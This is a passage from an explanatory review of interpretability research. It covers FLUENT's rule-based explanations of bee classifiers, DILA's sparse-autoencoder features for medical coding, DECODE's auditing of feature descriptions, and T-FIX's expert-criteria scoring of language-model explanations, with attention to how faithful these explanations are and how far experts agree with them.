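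Suppose the classifier predicts a bumble bee, and the detectors find a fuzzy body and no dense hair. (All the numbers here are invented.) The classifier gives this label to 90% of real bumble bees. The first detector finds 90% of fuzzy bodies, and half of all bees have one. The second is right about 80% of the bees without dense hair, and 60% of all bees have none. The bumble bee rule scores

0.9 × (0.9 × 0.5) × (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.194

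As the only rival, take a shortened sweat bee rule that requires no fuzzy body and no dense hair. If 5% of sweat bees receive the label "bumble bee", and the first detector wrongly finds a fuzzy body on 10% of the bees without one, the rival scores

0.05 × (0.1 × 0.5) × (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.0012

The bumble bee rule therefore has a confidence of 0.194 / (0.194 + 0.0012) = 0.99.

The classifier's label can outweigh a detector. If the first detector had found no fuzzy body, the scores would be 0.0216 and 0.0108, and the bumble bee rule would still win with a confidence of 0.67. The user would see an explanation based on a fuzzy body that the detector had not found. The explanation is reasonable if the detector is wrong, but the user can't see the conflict from the rule alone.

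Mirhaji and colleagues note that the score also tends to favour short rules, because every extra concept multiplies it by another number below 1. The full sweat bee rule is therefore at a disadvantage, since it has four concepts and the other two rules have only two each.

FLUENT illustrates the chosen rule for people who don't know the terms. For a concept that should be present, it hides one patch of the picture at a time and highlights the patch whose removal lowers the detector's score the most. For a concept that should be absent, it finds a similar picture that contains the concept and highlights the concept there.

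### Results with 12 backbones

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 backbones on two collections of pictures. The synthetic pictures contained 16 invented symbols and belonged to three classes, each with two rules, and the rule each picture satisfied was recorded when it was generated. The bee pictures were field photographs of six species in the three groups. The table gives percentages for five of the backbones on 300 synthetic pictures and 600 bee photographs, except that the figures for concepts come from separate test sets. "Class of rule" is how often the chosen rule belonged to the correct class, even if it was the wrong rule within that class.

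| Backbone | Synthetic: label | Synthetic: concepts | Synthetic: rule | Synthetic: class of rule | Bees: label | Bees: concepts | Bees: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 85.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, without supervised training | 94.7 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 94.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 43.8 |
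| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7 | 92.8 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B (larger training set) | 99.0 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.2 |

On the synthetic pictures, FLUENT chose the correct rule between 47.7% and 96.7% of the time, depending on the backbone. The third backbone in the table classified 94.7% of the pictures correctly, but its concept detectors were barely better than guessing, and FLUENT chose the correct rule only 54.0% of the time. Finding the right class and then picking one of its two rules at random would give a similar result. With ResNet-50, increasing the labelled positive examples of each concept from 100 to 500, and the negative examples by the same amount, raised rule accuracy from 35.3% to 69.7%.

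For the three weakest classifiers, all based on ResNets, the chosen rule was more accurate than the classifier by 26.7 to 46.3 percentage points. But for bees, the rule was less accurate than the classifier for all 12 backbones, by 1.5 to 21.8 points. Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that the detectors did worse on field photographs than on the selected pictures used to test them, because a bee's legs may be hidden or carry no pollen.

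The bee results are also uncertain because nobody checked which concepts were visible in each test photograph. The researchers assigned every sweat bee the same concepts, including pollen on its hind legs, whether or not the photograph showed any. A detector that correctly found no pollen would therefore count against the expected rule. All 600 test photographs were also among the 8,125 used to measure the classifier's error rates, and 447 of them appear to come from the same observation as a training photograph. Mirhaji and colleagues report both problems and conclude that the results don't show how FLUENT would perform on new observations.

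With ConvNeXt V2-L, the average confidence on bees was 0.967, but only 85.8% of the rules were correct. The researchers advise against using a confidence threshold to decide which explanations to show until someone has tested one.

They describe the rules as written by experts for this task, not as general criteria for identifying bees. They did not compare these rules with rules from laypeople or a language model, or with rules assigned to the wrong classes, and they have not yet tested the explanations on users.

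### Whether the chosen rule explains the classifier

Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule interprets the predicted evidence in the experts' terms and does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning. FLUENT's concept detectors are separate from the classifier, and FLUENT takes only the final label from the classifier. If the classifier recognised sweat bees by the flowers behind them, FLUENT could still display the rule about a green head and thorax.

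ResNet-50 misclassified 61% of the synthetic pictures, and a faithful explanation would help a user see why. For two-thirds of the pictures, however, FLUENT chose a rule for a different class from the one ResNet-50 had predicted, usually the correct class. That is impressive as a second attempt at classification, but a rule for another class cannot be the reason for ResNet-50's answer. FLUENT also keeps the original label, so a user would see ResNet-50's label beside a rule for a different class.

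A conflict between the rule and the label could still be a useful warning that something is wrong, but how useful depends on which of the two is wrong more often. With ConvNeXt V2-L on bees, the rule and the label disagreed for 83 photographs, and the published counts imply that the classifier was right about all of them. A person who checked these disagreements would have found 83 false alarms and neither of the classifier's two errors.

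DictXAI is more likely to explain the classifier faithfully, because it computes each contribution from the classifier itself, although the names of the atoms can still mislead. FLUENT could be checked in a similar way. It already hides patches of a picture to see how the concept detectors respond, and running the classifier on the same altered pictures would show whether hiding a green head and thorax changes the classifier's label.

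## Experts judging vocabularies and explanations made by machines

Experts wrote FLUENT's rules before the system produced any explanations. Writing rules in advance takes time clinicians rarely have and is impractical for a classifier with thousands of possible answers. Some researchers instead use an algorithm to find the concepts and a language model to name them, and ask experts only to check the result. The value of this check depends on what the researchers ask the experts to do.

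### DILA: naming thousands of medical features

Medical coding means assigning standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to a patient's notes, mostly for billing and research. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *DILA*, built a classifier for this task around a learned dictionary.

1. A medical language model turns each word of a note into a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, the tool Marks and colleagues used for SHIFT, rewrites that list as a sum of a few features.
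2. A table A holds a weight for every pair of feature and code. Its starting values come from the features found in each code's official description, and training adjusts them.
3. For code *c*, the classifier scores each word *t* by Σ f(t, i) · A(i, c), where f(t, i) is the strength of feature *i* in the word. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights across the note.
4. The classifier averages the words' original numbers under these weights, and a final layer predicts whether the code applies.

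Suppose a note has two words, "hematoma" and "the". "Hematoma" activates a head-injury feature with a strength of 3, the feature has a weight of 1 for a code, and "the" activates no features. The attention weights are then 0.95 for "hematoma" and 0.05 for "the". The dictionary determines how much each word counts, but the prediction uses the words' original numbers, which may contain information that no feature captures.

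The researchers named each feature by collecting the four text fragments that activated it most strongly and having OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical language model, describe their common theme in at most eight words. DILA's F1 was 54.9%, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary network the researchers trained the same way. They could not reproduce the ordinary network's published F1 of 59.6% with their smaller training batches.

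### Finding the odd fragment

Wu and colleagues first asked the language model whether a feature's four fragments had a medical theme in common. The answer was always yes, so they switched to a test the model could fail. The model was given the four fragments mixed with one that did not activate the feature, and had to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Two medical experts, a licensed physician and a medical scientist in training, took the same test on 100 randomly chosen features. For comparison, they also took it on units from the ordinary network and on fragments chosen at random, a control that most of the dictionary studies lack.

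| Source of the fragments | Expert 1 (%) | Expert 2 (%) | Language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DILA's features | 67 | 69 | 59 |
| Units of the ordinary network | 43 | 42 | 34 |
| Random fragments | 23 | 19 | 27 |

The dictionary was clearly easier to understand than the ordinary network, but the experts recognised a theme in only about 60% of DILA's features, allowing for lucky guesses. The language model did somewhat worse, partly because it missed connections that depend on medical knowledge. For example, it picked "massive blood loss" as the intruder among fragments about banding, although the two are related. Abbreviations were hard for everyone, and even the physician had trouble recalling what "rtr" stood for.

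The language model then took the test on all 6,088 features and passed on 3,524. If a guess is right 20% of the time, roughly 640 of those passes would be luck. The model also passed on 263 of the ordinary network's 768 units, but about half of those passes would be luck.

### Approving a description and using it

The experts also said whether they agreed with the machine's summaries. They saw only summaries of features that the language model had passed, 59 from DILA and 34 from the ordinary network. One expert accepted 83% of DILA's summaries and the other 92%, with an average confidence of at least 3.8 out of 4. Most rejections were for imprecision, such as "knee amputation" for fragments that specified an amputation above the knee. One summary gave the meaning of the abbreviation "ig ris" as insulin injections, which nothing in the text supported.

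These approval rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experts also accepted 79% and 82% of the ordinary network's summaries, even though the language model had probably passed about half of those units by luck. People who see a tidy summary next to four fragments can usually find some way in which it fits. Looking for an intruder is harder, and it showed a much clearer difference between the two networks.

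A stricter test is whether experts can use a description to predict what a feature responds to. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, ran this test on a medical search engine with learned features. Five clinicians read a feature's machine-written description and a new passage, then rated how likely the passage was to activate the feature. Their average rating was right for 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of a dictionary of thousands, so the result shows only how well the best descriptions work. They also report only the clinicians' average rating, so it is unclear how often individuals disagreed.

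### DECODE: agreement among machines as a guide

Nobody can read the descriptions of tens of thousands of features, so it would help to know which ones are likely to be wrong. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for identifying these, covering 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose language model. Three other language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each describe every feature, and the tool measures how closely the descriptions agree.

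It splits the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each phrase gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of phrases in its description, so that a wordy model doesn't count for more. The agreement score is

S = (1/3) · Σ ((m(k) − 1) / 2) · w(k)

where m(k) is the number of models that contributed to group *k* and w(k) is the total weight of its phrases. Suppose two models each write one phrase about missing things, and the third writes one phrase about missing things and another about legal citations. The first group has all three models and a weight of 2.5. The citation phrase stands alone and adds nothing, so S = 2.5/3 = 0.83.

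Agreement between language models doesn't guarantee that a description is correct, because similar models can make the same mistake. DECODE therefore also shows scores for how well each description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. A person then sorts the features in three stages.

- Do two similar features divide a concept arbitrarily? One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another only to "state". Each description was accurate, and the problem was visible only when someone compared the two.
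- Does the description fit the texts that activate the feature?
- If not, did the description miss a pattern of spelling or of context, or does the feature have no coherent pattern at all?

After each label, a small classifier learns from the person's choices, and it eventually labels the features that nobody has read.

### What three experts' time bought

The three people who tested DECODE were researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability. The paper calls them domain experts, but their domain is the study of models, not a field such as medicine. They earned $70 an hour and each spent about two hours labelling. They produced 138, 167 and 168 labels, at roughly 47 seconds per label. At that pace, one person would need over 200 hours and $15,000 to label every feature once.

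To judge the results, one of the paper's authors spent about eight hours labelling the 233 features that at least one expert had fully classified. The author consulted labels and written reasons from another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, so these reference labels are one person's opinion, formed with a model's help. The table shows macro F1 against these labels.

| Source of the labels | Macro F1 |
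|---|---|
| Automatic scores, no expert | .36 |
| One expert plus the classifier | .37–.41 |
| Two experts plus the classifier | .50–.54 |
| Three experts | .62 |
| One expert, only features that person read | .60–.65 |
| One expert's classifier, only features that person did not read | .23–.29 |

Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgments, but the last two rows suggest that the gain came mostly from having experts read more features. Three experts together scored no better than one expert alone on the features that expert had read. Majority voting changed 21 labels and added a net nine correct ones, while replacing the classifier's guesses with people's labels added a net 158. The study doesn't show that a second or third expert helps with the other 16,000 or so features, which no expert read.

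The experts recognised 67% to 87% of the features with no coherent pattern, while the automatic scores flagged only 10%. All three experts concluded that such features were the most common kind of failure. Results for the rarer categories are much less reliable. One expert's classifier, based on six examples, found 1,187 features whose descriptions missed a spelling pattern, while another's, based on three, found 70.

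Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are rough because only 33 features had labels from more than one person. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be. When a feature had no real pattern, some accepted a description that others considered too loose.

One expert read the machines' shared phrases before the texts. For a feature that the models described as "missing", this expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. The expert later found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts formed their own idea first and had no such reversals. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and advise showing the evidence before the machines' answer. The advice is sensible, though it is based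 on three features and one person. In these cases the machines' phrase made the expert too literal, whereas the more familiar worry is that people will accept whatever a machine suggests.

### T-FIX: turning experts' criteria into a score

The experts in the DILA and DECODE studies could read only a small share of the features. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) try to consult experts once and then score any number of explanations automatically. The explanations are paragraphs that language models write to justify their answers. The seven tasks are estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter, classifying supernovae and similar objects, rating politeness, recognising emotions, finding safe areas in gallbladder surgery, predicting cardiac arrest, and predicting sepsis.

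For each task, OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria. One criterion for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that being over 65 makes it progress faster. Ten experts across the three fields then removed, added and revised criteria, but left about 90% of the draft unchanged. It's hard to tell whether the draft was good or the experts were inclined to accept a reasonable list, because no experts wrote a list without seeing the machine's.

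A language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring.

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that the data don't support or that don't help explain the answer. About 77% of claims pass.
3. It groups the remaining claims under the criteria they relate to, and rates each group's match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. Each claim takes the highest rating among its groups, and rejected or unmatched claims get 0. The final score is the average over all claims.

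Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk makes five claims. A fever and a fast heart rate together fully meet a criterion about signs of inflammation, so each gets 1. "Advanced age" gets 0.5 because it leaves out the threshold of 65. The patient's "visible distress" isn't in the record, and arrival by ambulance matches no criterion, so both get 0. The explanation's score is the average, 2.5/5 = 0.5.

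The score is an average over the claims made, so it doesn't penalise omissions. An explanation containing only the claims that the patient is 80 and that age over 65 makes sepsis progress faster could score a perfect 1. Average Knowledge Capture, PSAT's measure, has the opposite weakness, because extra phrases can raise it but never lower it.

### Whether the score matches experts' judgments

Havaldar and colleagues checked the scoring in two ways. Six annotators reviewed 35 explanations, two annotators for each, and rated the scorer's matches to the criteria as 92% accurate. The annotators were PhD students in machine learning who had co-written the paper and whom the experts had trained. The kappa for their agreement on this step was only 0.405, though they may still have agreed on most matches. If both annotators call 90% of the matches correct, they will agree 82% of the time by chance,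 and a kappa of 0.405 then corresponds to agreeing about 89% of the time. But the low kappa leaves little evidence that they could reliably identify the scorer's mistakes.

The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and discussed them in interviews. The researchers report that the experts largely agreed with T-FIX's scores, but give no figure, so we don't know how closely the scores match the expert judgments they are meant to replace.

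The scorer gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supports a particular type of supernova, but the astronomers pointed out that many short-lived objects fade that way. Surgeons found claims about tissue that was not in the picture. Clinicians said that a risk factor for sepsis is not a diagnostic sign of it, and that real diagnosis is more flexible than a checklist.

The next table shows the range of scores for six models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when they were asked only to answer and explain. These models were available in January 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Three tasks have no accuracy figure because the researchers measured performance on them differently.

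| Task | T-FIX score | Accuracy of the answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter | .74–.90 | – |
| Supernovae | .63–.89 | 4–24 |
| Politeness | .83–.89 | – |
| Emotion | .87–.92 | 27–41 |
| Gallbladder surgery | .54–.76 | – |
| Cardiac arrest | .32–.68 | 39–68 |
| Sepsis | .36–.56 | 59–65 |

Prompting the models to reason step by step, or to question themselves first, did not consistently raise the scores. The absolute scores also depend on which model does the scoring. GPT-5.2 Pro's explanations of the maps scored .90 with GPT-5-mini and .65 with Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model, although the best and worst models stayed mostly the same.

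Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent correlation between explanation score and accuracy within the tasks, and treat the two as separate qualities. GPT-5-mini's explanations for supernovae scored .89, the highest of the six, but 81% of its answers were wrong, so a user who trusted an answer because the explanation sounded like an astronomer's would usually be misled.

### Expert agreement and faithfulness

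Havaldar and colleagues also distinguish agreement with experts from faithfulness, which T-FIX doesn't test. T-FIX checks claims against the data and the criteria, but never changes the data to see whether the model's answer changes. If it were used to test faithfulness, it could score a false explanation higher than a true one. For the depression classifier that relies on missing full stops, a true explanation would match no clinical criterion and score 0, while a false one about fatigue could score 1.

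Experts can also reject an explanation that is right. In *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), a medical coding model gave the word "and" a high attention weight for the code for an infected surgical wound. Any clinician would call that irrelevant. But a language model's numbers for a word also reflect the words around it, and a sparse autoencoder found a feature for wounds that fail to heal in the numbers for this "and". When the researchers subtracted such features from the highlighted words' numbers and reran the final prediction, the probability of the predicted code fell greatly, while the probabilities of other codes changed little. The highlight on "and" may therefore have been faithful to how the model made its prediction.

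*DILA* also includes a weaker removal test. Zeroing the weights between a note's active features and its most likely code lowered that code's probability by 0.95 on average. No other code changed, which was guaranteed because each code has its own weights. The drop shows that the code depends on its attention weights as a whole. The test can't show which named concept mattered, because every word counts equally once all the weights for active features are zero.

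In one of DILA's tests, experts' surprise was more useful than their approval. Two medical experts saw a feature with its summary and chose which of two sets of codes the classifier linked to it. One was right 73% of the time and the other 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. In many of their errors, the feature was clear but the classifier had linked it to the wrong codes, for example by connecting athlete's foot with ovarian cancer. An expert who fails to predict such a link has found a fault in the classifier, provided that the link affects its predictions.

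Fixing these faults is harder than finding them. The classifier often wrongly assigned the code for injecting platelet inhibitors, which are drugs that prevent clots. One feature linked to that code was about trisomy, a chromosome disorder. When Wu and colleagues removed the inappropriate links, false positives fell from 164 to 158, but missed cases rose from 66 to 68.
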